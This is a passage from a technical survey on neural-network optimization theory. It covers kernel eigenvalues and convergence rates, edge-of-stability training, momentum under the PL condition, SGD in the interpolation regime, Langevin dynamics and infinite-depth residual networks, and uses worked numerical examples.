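The third column resembles random labels, whose components Arora and colleagues found to be nearly uniform. Such labels are not concentrated in the fast directions, so nearly all the loss remains after a million units of time. The comparison exaggerates the slowdown in real networks. Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slowed training by only a small factor, so K in those networks can't have behaved like the fixed K here.

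Marreddy and Liu use the power law to derive a step count. Up to constants and logarithms, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε in 1/η times the smaller of ε^(−q/(q−1)) and n^q steps. The second term is the usual 1/λ_min. They argue that their count is better in practice because ε is usually much larger than λ_min, but it is better only if ε exceeds about n^(1−q), which is a stricter condition. With n = 50,000, ε = 10⁻⁴ and q = 2, the first term is 10⁸ and the second is 2.5 × 10⁹. With q = 1.5 there is no gain, because the first term is 10¹² and the second is only about 10⁷.

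Training until the slowest directions converge can even be harmful. Hou and colleagues consider noisy labels and an adversary who can shift each test input by a small distance r. If gradient flow on the limit kernel stops at the right time, the worst-case error shrinks with n and r at the best rate any method can achieve. Once the training time passes n^(1+6/d), the error is at least of order log(n r^d), because the network has fitted the noise with sharp spikes at the training points. They needed their bound on λ_0 to show that even the slowest direction has converged by then.

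### When extra neurons remove the exponential rate

As n grows, λ_0 tends to zero, and with infinitely many examples there may be no exponential rate. Xu and Du (2023) give an example in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels come from one ReLU neuron, σ(v · x), and the loss is the population loss, which averages over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set. A network with a single neuron learns v at an exponential rate. With two or more neurons, gradient descent from a random start still converges to zero loss, but the loss after T steps is of order T⁻³. They also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow.

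A rough calculation with two neurons gives the same exponent. Near a solution, the weight vectors are v/2 + u and v/2 − u for some small u perpendicular to v. If both neurons are active on an input, their outputs add up to v · x, which is correct, and if both are inactive the output is also correct. The error is nonzero only on a thin wedge of inputs that activate exactly one of them. The probability of landing in the wedge is proportional to ‖u‖, and the error there is also of order ‖u‖. Therefore

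L ∼ ‖u‖ · ‖u‖² = ‖u‖³ and d‖u‖/dt ∼ −‖u‖²,

which gives ‖u‖ ∼ 1/t and L ∼ t⁻³. The squared gradient is of order ‖u‖⁴, so its ratio to the loss goes to zero with ‖u‖ and the PL condition fails near this solution. A lone neuron has no partner to disagree with, and its loss near v is an ordinary quadratic bowl.

This does not contradict the theorems about finite training sets. With n examples, the wedge is likely to contain no examples once ‖u‖ is well below 1/n, and the disagreement then adds exactly zero training error. The result does show that adding neurons doesn't necessarily speed up training. The kernel proofs use width to keep K close to a limit whose smallest eigenvalue is positive, but here that eigenvalue has no positive lower bound.

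### How far K moves, and how well lazy networks do

All the rates above assume that K barely changes. Lyu's small networks met that condition at widths in the thousands, while in the network that Aich and colleagues trained on handwritten digits the smallest eigenvalue fell by about a fifth. For image classifiers, the direction in which K moves matters as well as the distance. Marreddy and Liu review several studies of the alignment

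y^T K y / (‖y‖² ‖K‖),

which is large when the labels lie along the top eigenvectors of K. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan found in 2022 that networks with small starting weights first go through a phase in which this alignment rises. Jiang, Cohen and Li reported in 2025 that larger step sizes also increase it and shift the labels towards the leading eigenvectors. Movement of this kind speeds training up, since the error then lies in directions that shrink quickly, and a bound computed from the initial K misses the benefit.

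St-Arnaud and colleagues question how lazy wide networks are. In their experiments with wide ReLU networks, the change in each neuron's activation vanished as the width grew, but the combined change across the last hidden layer did not. They also prove that these activations do not stay constant during training, and conclude that the division between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. Their finding is compatible with a nearly constant K. If each of m activations changes by about 1/√m, the activation vector moves a distance of order 1, but its norm is of order √m, so the relative change still vanishes.

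Chizat and colleagues' image classifiers did far worse on CIFAR10 when trained lazily. In a broader 2020 comparison by Lee and co-authors, which St-Arnaud and colleagues cite, predictions from the limit kernel often beat finite-width networks but usually did worse than conventional convolutional ones. Small eigenvalues probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. The limit kernel's prediction has a closed formula, so it can be computed directly, without waiting for the slow directions to converge. Chizat and colleagues instead ran gradient descent and stopped before those directions had converged.

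## Step sizes: what the theorems allow and what practice uses

How long the slow directions take to converge depends on the step size η as well as the eigenvalues. On a fixed kernel, gradient descent is stable for any η below 2/λ_max. The convergence proofs usually require much smaller steps, but full-batch training of real networks is fastest with steps large enough to keep it at or slightly past the stability limit for much of the run.

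### What a small step costs

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights has 1,000 training inputs of unit length, its limit kernel has λ_0 = 0.01, and we want to cut the loss by a factor of a million. The diagonal entries of the kernel are all ½, so its eigenvalues sum to 500 and none exceeds 500. A step size of 1/500 is therefore safe. If the kernel stays fixed, each step multiplies the loss in the slowest direction by (1 − 0.01/500)², and training takes about 350,000 steps.

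Du and colleagues' theorem caps η at order λ_0/n², because their proof counts the squared length of each jump as a possible increase in the loss. With the hidden constant set to 1, the cap is 10⁻⁸. The theorem then guarantees only that each step removes a fraction ηλ_0/2, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹, of the loss. At that rate, the millionfold reduction takes about 3 × 10¹¹ steps, which is almost nine years at a thousand steps per second, compared with six minutes for the fixed kernel.

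Most of this restriction comes from the proof, since Lee and colleagues' theorem for smooth activations allows steps close to the stability limit. Zhang and Peyré's step-size cap for linear networks is also cautious, though it does not depend on the networks' dimensions. A cap fixed before training has to allow for the worst point the weights might reach, whereas the true stability limit depends on where they go.

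### Sharpness and the kernel

The local stability limit comes from the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the squared loss,

∇²L = J^T J + Σ r_i ∇²f(x_i), summed over the n examples.

The second term shrinks with the residuals and vanishes at a perfect fit. J^T J has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K = J J^T, so at zero training error the sharpness is exactly λ_max(K). Far from a solution, the sharpness and λ_max(K) can differ. For example, the two-weight network f = a·b·x, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, has K = 0 but sharpness 1 at the origin.

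On that network's solution curve ab = 1, the sharpness is a² + b². It is 2 at a = b = 1 and grows without limit towards either end of the curve. A linear model has the same sharpness at all its solutions, so a step size that is too large at one solution is too large at every other. In a neural network, the weights can move to a flatter solution where that step size is stable.

### What happens in real training

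Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness throughout training. Their main example was a tanh network with two hidden layers of width 200, trained by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR10 images with the mean squared error. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continually but never reached 600, and training finished without problems. They called this rise "progressive sharpening".

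With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose to 2/η = 200 and the weights began to oscillate more and more widely along the top eigenvector, as they would on a quadratic function. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but then came down again, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. For the rest of training, the loss fell unevenly while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 midway through a run, the sharpness immediately rose again until it reached the new limit of 300.

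The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, deep linear networks and a transformer trained on text. With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because that loss flattens out once the network classifies with confidence. The largest eigenvalue of K keeps growing, however.

Avoiding this regime takes many more steps. For a VGG image classifier on the full CIFAR10 set, they approximated gradient flow numerically and found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 before the network reached 99 per cent training accuracy. A step size that stayed stable throughout would have to be below 0.0009 and would need at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329. (These step sizes are for a loss averaged over the examples, which allows step sizes n times larger than the summed loss used above.) In their tests, setting η to 1/sharpness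 at every step performed worse than fixing it at 1/sharpness at the start, even though the fixed step size often increased the loss.

This breaks the assumption behind every finite-step guarantee so far, that the sharpness stays below 2/η along the path. The kernel theorems derive this bound from K staying nearly constant, but the VGG's sharpness grew about 350-fold. Such growth does not by itself lower the smallest eigenvalue of K, and it does not affect the theorems for gradient flow, which has no step size. Until the sharpness reached 2/η, gradient descent followed gradient flow closely in many of the networks, including the VGG. Cohen and colleagues also found that sharpness grew less in wider networks, as the kernel theory predicts, and in shallower networks and on easier tasks.

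### Why the oscillations do not grow forever

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) uses the cubic term in the expansion of the loss to explain why gradient descent recovers, which a quadratic approximation cannot do. Let S be the sharpness, and suppose the weights are a distance z from a reference point along the top eigenvector. The gradient contains the term Sz along the eigenvector, which causes the oscillation, and an extra term ½z²∇S. Each gradient descent step therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and this effect grows with z².

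Let e be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, let A = −∇L · ∇S be the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let B = ‖∇S‖². In the simplest case, one step gives

z(k+1) = −(1 + ηe) z(k),

e(k+1) = e(k) + η(A − Bz(k)²/2).

When e is positive, z changes sign and grows at each step. Once z² exceeds 2A/B, the sharpness falls until e is negative and the oscillation dies down. Then the sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats. Apart from the sign flips, these are the equations of the predator-prey model, in which two populations rise and fall in turn. The equations conserve a quantity that fixes the size of the cycle. An oscillation that has shrunk to a tenth of its balanced size, √(2A/B), will next peak at about 2.5 times the balanced size.

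On average, the oscillation cancels the sharpness's tendency to rise. Damian and colleagues showed that gradient descent stays close to a smoother path that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at most 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the oscillation adds z²/η to it, which explains the spikes. Experiments with small fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks agreed with the predictions, though some runs, especially those with the logistic loss, needed a more general version of the equations.

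Their theorem assumes that A is positive, so it takes progressive sharpening as given. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the limit, and it covers only about 1/(η√A) steps. It does not prove convergence, so it gives no exponential rate.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid tracking the individual oscillations by averaging over them. The average of z is zero but the average of z² is not, so the averaged weights follow

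dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of z². While the sharpness sits at 2/η, only one value of σ² keeps it there, σ² = 2A/B, which is the square of the balanced oscillation above. The resulting "central flow" is gradient flow with the component of the gradient along ∇S removed. A more general version allows several eigenvalues to be at the limit at once, which is common in practice and makes the individual oscillations chaotic. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR10, the flow stayed close to gradient descent throughout, and it correctly predicted the size of the oscillations in three directions at once.

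Along the central flow, the loss never rises. It falls at rate η‖∇L‖² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between ∇L and the line along ∇S. This is sin²φ times the rate under gradient flow at the same point, so at 60 degrees the loss falls three quarters as fast. If the PL condition holds with constant μ, then dL/dt ≤ −2ημ sin²φ · L, and the loss decays exponentially as long as φ stays above some positive constant. If ∇L and ∇S become parallel, the flow stops, even if the loss is still positive. A step size can therefore be too large for gradient descent to reach zero training error even when the oscillations stay bounded.

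The derivation of the central flow is heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental. The flow becomes less accurate as the step size grows, and large spikes can also make it inaccurate, more often with cross-entropy than with mean squared error.

### Convergence proofs for large steps

Rigorous proofs exist for much simpler models. The two-weight network already has most of the behaviour. Its flattest solution, a = b = 1, has sharpness 2, so a step size of 1 is the largest at which gradient descent can settle on any solution. Here is how it behaves for step sizes on both sides of 1:

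| Step size η | 2/η | Start (a, b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | (2.1, 0.5) | The loss falls by over a quarter per step from the outset |
| 0.5 | 4 | (2.1, 0.5) | The loss rises from 0.00125 to 0.15 in 11 steps, then falls, eventually by about half per step |
| 1 | 2 | a = b, near 1 | The loss after k steps is about 1/(8k) |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | a = b, near 1 | The loss ends up alternating between 0.028 and 0.018 |

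With η = 0.5, K starts at 4.66, above the limit of 4. The growing oscillation reduces the imbalance a² − b², and K settles at 3.37, where convergence is exponential again. With η = 1.05, both weights end up jumping between 0.873 and 1.091, values on either side of the solution.

MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proved that gradient descent with step size η has three possible outcomes near the flattest solution. Their result covers any product of scalar weights fitted to one example, and other models that meet their geometric conditions. If 2/η is above the sharpness of the flattest solution, gradient descent may start out unstable, but it then converges exponentially to a solution that is not quite the flattest. If the two are equal, the distance to the flattest solution shrinks as 1/√k after k steps, so the loss falls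 as 1/k. If 2/η is slightly lower, every solution is too sharp for the step size. The weights then converge exponentially to a two-step cycle around the flattest solution, and the loss does not converge to zero.

*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) removed the restriction to one training example and repaired a flawed proof in the earlier paper. With many examples, the residual oscillates along the top eigenvector and shrinks exponentially along the others. The result requires K to be nonsingular on the whole solution set, as the kernel theorems do, and its largest eigenvalue to be distinct near the flattest solutions. The paper verifies these and its other conditions for products of any number of matrices, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output and the target has full rank and a single largest singular value.

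In both papers, the weights start close to a flat solution. MacDonald and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training gets the weights close to the solution set while the sharpness is still rising. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) cites results showing that very large steps rule out convergence from arbitrary starting points.

In real networks the final sharpness lies just below 2/η, which the two-weight network does not reproduce, since 3.37 is well below 4. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, noted that other simple models have the same defect and constructed one that does end just below the limit. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, explains when this happens for losses of the form ℓ(ab), where ℓ has a minimum with positive curvature. The condition is that

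3(ℓ‴)² − ℓ″ℓ⁗ > 0

at the minimum. Gan proved that gradient descent with small η then converges from a start near a solution whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, and that the final sharpness is 2/η minus a term proportional to η. For ℓ(z) = (z² − 1)², which gives the model of Zhu and colleagues, the expression equals 1,536 and the term is 8η, so with η = 0.01 the sharpness ends near 199.92 instead of 200. The plain squared loss has no third or fourth derivative, so the expression is zero and the theorem does not apply. It does cover the binary cross-entropy when its minimum is at a finite output.

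### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, which changes the stability limit. With a fraction of 0.9 on a quadratic function, Polyak's version is stable up to a sharpness of 3.8/η, while Nesterov's version is stable only up to about 1.36/η. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 experiments showed the sharpness rising to the limit in each case and staying there.

Momentum is attractive mainly because it can speed up training. Gradient descent on a function with smoothness β and PL constant μ needs on the order of (β/μ) log(1/ε) steps to reach error ε. If the function is strongly convex, Nesterov's method replaces the condition number β/μ in this bound with its square root. For the kernel with λ_0 = 0.01 and eigenvalues up to 500, the condition number is 50,000 and its square root is about 224, so the 350,000 steps would fall to a few thousand. Proofs of this speed-up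 for neural networks assume the network is so overparameterised that training resembles minimising a quadratic.

Under the PL condition alone, no method that uses only gradients can improve on gradient descent's worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. Yue, Fang and Lin (2022), in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions*, constructed a PL function on which every such method needs on the order of (β/μ) log(1/ε) gradients to reach error ε. Its variables form a chain, and each gradient reveals at most one new variable. The chain has about log(1/ε) blocks of about β/μ variables each, and the error stays above ε until the method has worked through half of the blocks. Small dents in the function make it non-convex and keep momentum from getting through a block any faster. This is a worst-case result, and a network's loss may be easier to minimise.

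Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, adds the requirement that the negative gradient points at least roughly towards a minimum w*:

∇L(w) · (w − w*) ≥ a ‖∇L(w)‖ ‖w − w*‖

for some a between 0 and 1. In other words, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is at least a. Suppose also that the excess loss lies between (μ_0/2)‖w − w*‖² and (β_0/2)‖w − w*‖². Momentum then has the better guaranteed rate when

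a ≥ (β_0/μ_0)^(1/4) · √(μ/β).

With μ/β = 10⁻⁶ and β_0/μ_0 = 10⁴, the threshold is 0.01, so the gradient may point more than 89 degrees away from the target. If it pointed exactly at the target, momentum's guaranteed rate would be about 100 times faster. The guarantee holds with high probability because Hermant analyses a version of Nesterov's method with random coefficients. Researchers had previously proposed strong quasar-convexity, which also restricts the gradient's direction, as a sufficient condition, but Hermant showed that Yue and colleagues' hard function satisfies it too.

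The criterion can miss a real speed-up. On a quadratic with a condition number of 10,000, momentum provably helps even though a is only about 0.02, below the threshold of 0.1. Hermant attributes this to taking the worst value of each constant separately, since the gradient is least aligned with the direction to the minimum at points where the PL inequality is loose. The basic condition also assumes a single minimum, whereas an overparameterised network has a surface of them. Hermant therefore gives a version that measures alignment towards a chosen minimum and requires it to be good only on a weighted average along the path, so training can pass through regions where the gradient points the wrong way.

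## Training with noise: stochastic gradients and Langevin dynamics

Nearly every guarantee so far is for gradient descent that uses all n training examples at every step. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, and noise normally stops a method with a fixed step size from converging. Overparameterised networks are an exception, because the noise fades as the network fits its data.

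### Why the noise fades

Let L be the average of the single-example losses ℓ_i = ½r_i². The gradient of ℓ_i is r_i times the gradient of the output f(x_i). If the network fits every example, every r_i is zero, so every batch gradient is zero.

Suppose a model has a single weight, f = w, and is trained on two examples. If their labels are +1 and −1, the best weight is w = 0, but each example still has a gradient of size 1 there. SGD that uses one example at a time therefore keeps fluctuating around zero, and its average excess loss settles at η/(2(2 − η)), which is 0.026 for η = 0.1 and 0.013 for η = 0.05. If both labels are 1, each step multiplies the error w − 1 by 1 − η, and the loss goes to zero exponentially.

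Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, proved an exponential rate of this kind for strongly convex losses. *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning* (2018) calls the effect "automatic variance reduction" because the variance of the gradient shrinks with the square of the error. Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018), in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, replaced strong convexity with the PL condition.

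### The expected loss after one step

Suppose each batch contains b independently drawn examples, and let g be the average of their gradients. Let S be an upper bound on the sharpness of L, and S_1 an upper bound on the sharpness of any single ℓ_i. One step then gives

L(w′) ≤ L(w) − η ∇L · g + (S/2) η² ‖g‖².

On average g equals ∇L, so the middle term gives the same progress as gradient descent. The noise enters through the average of ‖g‖², which is

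(1 − 1/b) ‖∇L‖² + (1/b) · (average of ‖∇ℓ_i‖²).

To bound the second part, imagine a step of size 1/S_1 down the gradient of ℓ_i alone. It would lower ℓ_i by at least ‖∇ℓ_i‖²/(2S_1), and ℓ_i cannot go below zero, so ‖∇ℓ_i‖² ≤ 2S_1ℓ_i. The average is therefore at most 2S_1L. If the PL condition holds with constant μ and minimum loss zero, then for η ≤ 2/S the expected loss obeys

E[L(w′)] ≤ [1 − 2μη + η²S(μ(b − 1) + S_1)/b] · L(w).

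The noise term is proportional to L, so it shrinks along with the loss. If the minimum loss were positive, a constant term would remain, and the loss would stall above its minimum.

The bracket is smallest at

η = μb / (S(μ(b − 1) + S_1)),

where it equals 1 − μη. The theorem of Bassily and colleagues states a different step size. At b = 1 it is exactly twice the best one, and their own recursion then guarantees no progress, but halving it restores an exponential rate.

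With one example per batch, the best step size is μ/(S·S_1), and each step removes a fraction μ²/(S·S_1) of the expected loss. Gradient descent with η = 1/S removes a fraction μ/S per step. The best step size grows in proportion to the batch size b when b is small, and levels off at 1/S once b is well above S_1/μ.

### How pessimistic the bound is

Consider again the two-layer network with 1,000 unit-length inputs, λ_0 = 0.01 and no eigenvalue above 500. If K stays fixed, the average loss has μ = 10⁻⁵ and S = S_1 = ½. The PL bound guarantees that gradient descent reduces the loss a millionfold in about 690,000 steps. For SGD with one example per step, the recursion guarantees the same reduction in about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ steps. To get close to gradient descent's step size, the batch would have to be much larger than 50,000, but the training set has only 1,000 examples.

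SGD does far better than this when K is fixed, because the loss is then convex. With η = 1/S_1 = 2, each single-example step multiplies the expected squared distance to the nearest solution by at most 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁵. The 690,000 steps of gradient descent are therefore also enough for SGD, although each SGD step uses one example instead of 1,000. Bassily and colleagues proved a similar result for convex losses, and left open whether the small step is necessary under the PL condition alone.

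*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) calculates the exact largest stable step for a linear neuron trained on batches of b examples. With N inputs of equal variance, this step is b/(N + b + 1) times the limit for gradient descent. For 100 inputs, the fraction is about 1 per cent with a single example, half with a batch of 100 and 91 per cent with a batch of 1,000. The step levels off at a batch size that depends on the number of input directions that carry much of the variance, not on μ. Larger batches do not reduce the number of examples needed to train the neuron.

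For non-convex losses, *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (2026) shows that SGD close to a solution eventually converges at the best rate for strongly convex quadratics with the same curvature bounds. The slow rate in the recursion is therefore a worst case for the phase before SGD gets close to a solution.

### Large steps for wide networks

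Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2018), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, justified a larger step size by assuming the strong growth condition, under which the average of ‖∇ℓ_i‖² is at most ρ‖∇L‖². Each step of size 1/(ρS) then reduces the expected loss by a fraction μ/(ρS). This helps only if ρ is moderate. The PL condition alone guarantees only ρ ≤ S_1/μ, which gives the same rate as the recursion.

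In practice ρ may not stay moderate. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Aiming towards the minimizers*, measured the ratio in a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, and it grew almost linearly over 1,000 passes through the data. They proposed a condition on the gradient's direction instead, much as Hermant later did for momentum. If w̄ is the solution nearest to w, they require

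∇L(w) · (w − w̄) ≥ θL(w)

for some θ > 0. They also require L to be at least (a/2)‖w − w̄‖² for some a > 0, which follows from the PL condition. Expanding the squared distance after one step, and using the bound on ‖∇ℓ_i‖² again, gives

E‖w′ − w̄‖² ≤ (1 − aη(θ − S_1η)) ‖w − w̄‖².

The best step size is θ/(2S_1), which does not depend on the small constant a, and the fraction removed is proportional to a/S_1 instead of (a/S_1)^2.

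Wide networks with smooth activations and a linear output satisfy both conditions, with θ = 1, on a ball of radius R around the initial weights. The width must be of order nR^(6H+2)/λ² up to logarithms, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial K, as in the PL argument of Liu, Zhu and Belkin. SGD with a step size of constant order, even with one example per batch, needs about (1/λ) log(1/ε) steps to reduce the squared distance to the solutions by a factor ε, which matches the rate of gradient descent.

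Noise also increases the width that the guarantee requires. SGD may leave the ball, and keeping the probability of this below δ requires a radius R of order 1/(δ√λ). The required width therefore contains the factor δ^(−(6H+2)). For a 10% chance of failure, this factor is 10⁸ with one hidden layer and 10³² with five. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues suggest accepting a fixed chance of failure, running SGD several times and keeping a run that has low loss on a few sampled examples.

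This theorem does not cover ReLU networks. Polaczyk and Cyranka knew of no explicit ReLU result that allows a step size larger than order 1/n², and their own theorem for two-layer ReLU networks does not specify the step size. The deep ReLU theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song also covers SGD. Step sizes are less restricted in practice. In another MNIST experiment by Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, SGD and full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1 needed about the same number of steps, and the ranges of step sizes that worked differed by a factor of 20.

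### One run instead of the average

A bound on the expected loss also limits the loss of a single run, by Markov's inequality, but only after division by the allowed failure probability δ. Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026), in *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, improved this under the PL condition with exact fitting. If S bounds the curvature of every ℓ_i and η = μ/(5S²), then with probability at least 1 − δ

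L(k) ≤ δ^(−1/2) · (1 − μ²/(5S²))^(k/2) · L(0).

For a one-in-a-million failure probability, the factor in front is 1,000 instead of a million, but the exponential rate is slower.

For strongly convex losses they proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because SGD can by chance draw only examples whose gradients are already zero. If a network fits all but one of 50,000 photographs, the chance that 50,000 random draws miss the remaining one is 37 per cent. During such a streak the weights do not move, whatever the step size.

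### Noise of constant strength

Langevin dynamics adds random kicks to gradient flow whose strength does not depend on the loss. Tsipory and colleagues use the kicks as a tool for proving convergence. Their weights follow

dw = −∇L dt − (1/β) Λw dt + √(2/β) dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and β is the inverse temperature, so a large β means little noise. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are one over the variances of the random starting weights. The Λ term is a weight decay that exactly balances the noise, so without training data the distribution of the weights would never change. With data, the long-run density is p_∞ = p_0 e^(−βL)/Z, where p_0 is the density of the starting weights and Z is the average of e^(−βL) over random starts.

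A version of the second law of thermodynamics applies here. The distribution p_t at time t never moves away from p_∞, in the sense that the average of (p_t/p_∞)² under p_∞ cannot grow. At the start that average is Z · E_0[e^(βL)], where E_0 is the average over random starting weights. Since p_∞/p_0 is at most 1/Z, the average of (p_t/p_0)² under p_0 is at most E_0[e^(βL)] at every later time. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for any non-negative quantity φ of the weights,

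E_t[φ] ≤ √(E_0[e^(βL)]) · √(E_0[φ²]).

The right-hand side involves only untrained networks, yet it bounds φ at every moment of training.

For large β, however, the first factor can be infinite, because random networks occasionally give large outputs. Tsipory and colleagues therefore prove a family of such inequalities with an adjustable exponent α > 1. Setting α = 2 gives the inequality above, with a slightly larger first factor. Choosing α − 1 of order 1/β keeps the first factor bounded but raises the second to a small power.

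Now let φ be 1 if λ_min(K) is below some threshold and 0 otherwise. The inequality becomes

P_t(K is bad) ≤ C · P_0(K is bad)^(c/β),

for constants C and c. If c = 1, β = 100 and an untrained network has a bad K with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, then at any later time the probability is at most C · 10⁻¹⁰.

Let λ_1 be the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's kernel, the matrix whose entries are the average product of a random neuron's outputs on two examples. For a network of width m, Tsipory and colleagues show that λ_min(K) is below order mλ_1 at initialization with probability only exp(−cmλ_1/n), up to logarithms. Raising this probability to a power of order 1/β replaces n with βn in the exponent. The result is still tiny if m is well above βn/λ_1, which is the theorem's condition on the width.

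The argument does not rely on lazy training, in which the weights stay near their starting values. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) instead bounds the probability that the weights leave that regime. The new inequality holds at each moment separately, so a single long run may still occasionally pass through a bad K. The theorem therefore bounds the expected loss.

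### The floor under the loss

The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth with bounded, smooth activations such as tanh. With ordinary initialisation and β at least of order n/λ_1, the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor above zero, at a rate of order mλ_1/n that does not depend on the noise. Older analyses, which rely on the weights reaching their long-run distribution, give rates that can be exponentially slow in β.

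The floor comes from the curvature of the loss. Random kicks raise the average loss at the rate (1/β) tr(∇²L), and near a fit tr(∇²L) is about tr(K)/n. The gradient lowers the loss at a rate of at least 2λ_min(K)L/n. Leaving weight decay aside, the two balance at

L ≈ tr(K) / (2β λ_min(K)).

In a two-layer network that is wider than its input, tr(K) is of order nm and λ_min(K) is of order mλ_1, so the floor is of order n/(βλ_1) and halves when β doubles. For deep networks, the proof gives a floor of order n²/β if λ_1 is constant.

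A lower floor needs a wider network, because the width has to grow with β. Suppose n = 1,000, the target loss is 0.01, and λ_1 and all the constants are 1. A two-layer network then needs β = 10⁵ and a width of 10⁸, and a deep one needs β = 10⁸ and a width of 10¹¹. The theorem applies to deep networks at width n²/λ_1², but the floor there is of order n, far above the initial loss, so a useful guarantee needs a width of order n³. Nguyen and Mondelli needed only n² without noise, so this proof requires a wider network when there is noise.

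To fit random labels, Langevin dynamics needs β to grow at least as fast as n. An earlier result bounds the expected gap between the loss on new data and on training data by about √(β/n) when the initial loss is of order 1. If β grew more slowly than n, this gap would vanish, and a network that fitted random labels would also predict them on new data, which is impossible.

### Switching the noise off

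For two-layer networks, Tsipory and colleagues remove the floor by stopping the noise and the weight decay at a fixed time and continuing with gradient flow. By then the loss is small and K is probably well conditioned, so the weights need to move only a short distance, and the usual argument that the loss falls while the weights move little applies from that point on. The probability of reaching zero loss tends to 1 with β of order n and width of order n², up to logarithms, provided that the input dimension is much smaller than √n. CIFAR10 does not meet this condition, because √n is about 224 for its 50,000 training examples and each image has 3,072 numbers. They expect the result to extend to deep networks but have not proved it.

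They also trained a two-layer network with β equal to 10n, 50n and 100n, and once without noise. The loss levelled off at a height proportional to 1/β, as predicted. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which contains the inner products of the hidden layer's outputs, stayed away from zero throughout. With noise, the Jacobian J turned substantially away from its initial direction, measured by cosine distance, so this training was not lazy. This does not by itself show that the network learned useful features, because noise and weight decay would turn J even without any data, by gradually replacing each starting weight with a fresh random one.

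The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, finite step sizes, or SGD, whose noise has a different strength in each direction and changes with the weights. It also fails under the mean-field scaling of Chizat and colleagues, where neurons keep moving at infinite width. This is because the floor then requires β to be at least of order nm, while the width condition requires m to be at least of order βn, and no network satisfies both.

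## Residual networks and transformers of infinite depth

A separate group of proofs uses the mean-field scaling, in which a layer's output is an average over its neurons, and lets the number of layers go to infinity. These proofs concern residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Transformers have the same structure.

### Layers as a continuous flow

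A residual network with D layers computes

z_{k+1} = z_k + (1/D) v_k(z_k),

where v_k is the function of layer k, called its residual block. As D grows, the corrections shrink and merge into a continuous motion dz/ds = v_s(z), with s running from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Depth s and training time t are now both continuous. The theorems of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song and of Zou and Gu do not survive this limit, because the widths they require grow with depth.

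In the simplest case, the state is a single number and the block is v_s(z) = a(s)z. For the input 1, the output is F = e^A, where A is the total of a(s) over all depths, and K equals F². If the weights start at zero and the target is 2, K rises from 1 to 4 and the error falls exponentially. If the target is −1, F falls towards zero but stays positive, so K also tends to zero and the loss approaches ½, even though the gradient is nonzero at all finite weights. A PL inequality holds at every point, but its constant, e^(2A), tends to zero as A goes to minus infinity. A proof of exponential convergence therefore has to show that the weights stay within a bounded distance of their initial values.

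### Blocks with trainable output weights

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2021), in *On global convergence of ResNets*, proved exponential convergence at infinite depth for blocks of the form v_s(z) = W_s φ(z), where φ is a fixed list of nonlinear features and gradient descent trains only the matrices W_s. A fixed matrix A embeds the input in q dimensions, and a fixed matrix B maps the final state to the output. Each block is linear in its own weights, but the network is not linear in all the weights together, because each block acts on the state that earlier blocks produced, so K changes during training.

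The squared gradient at depth s is p^T G p. The vector p lists the n error vectors that backpropagation carries back to that depth, and G contains the inner products φ(z_i) · φ(z_j) between the training examples' features. Let R bound the size of the weights and κ the steepness of a block per unit of weight. The flow can bring two states closer together by a factor of at most e^(−κR), so distinct inputs stay apart at every depth and the smallest eigenvalue of G stays above some λ > 0. Backpropagation also shrinks an error vector by at most e^(−κR). With b the smallest singular value of B and the loss averaged over the examples, the PL constant is

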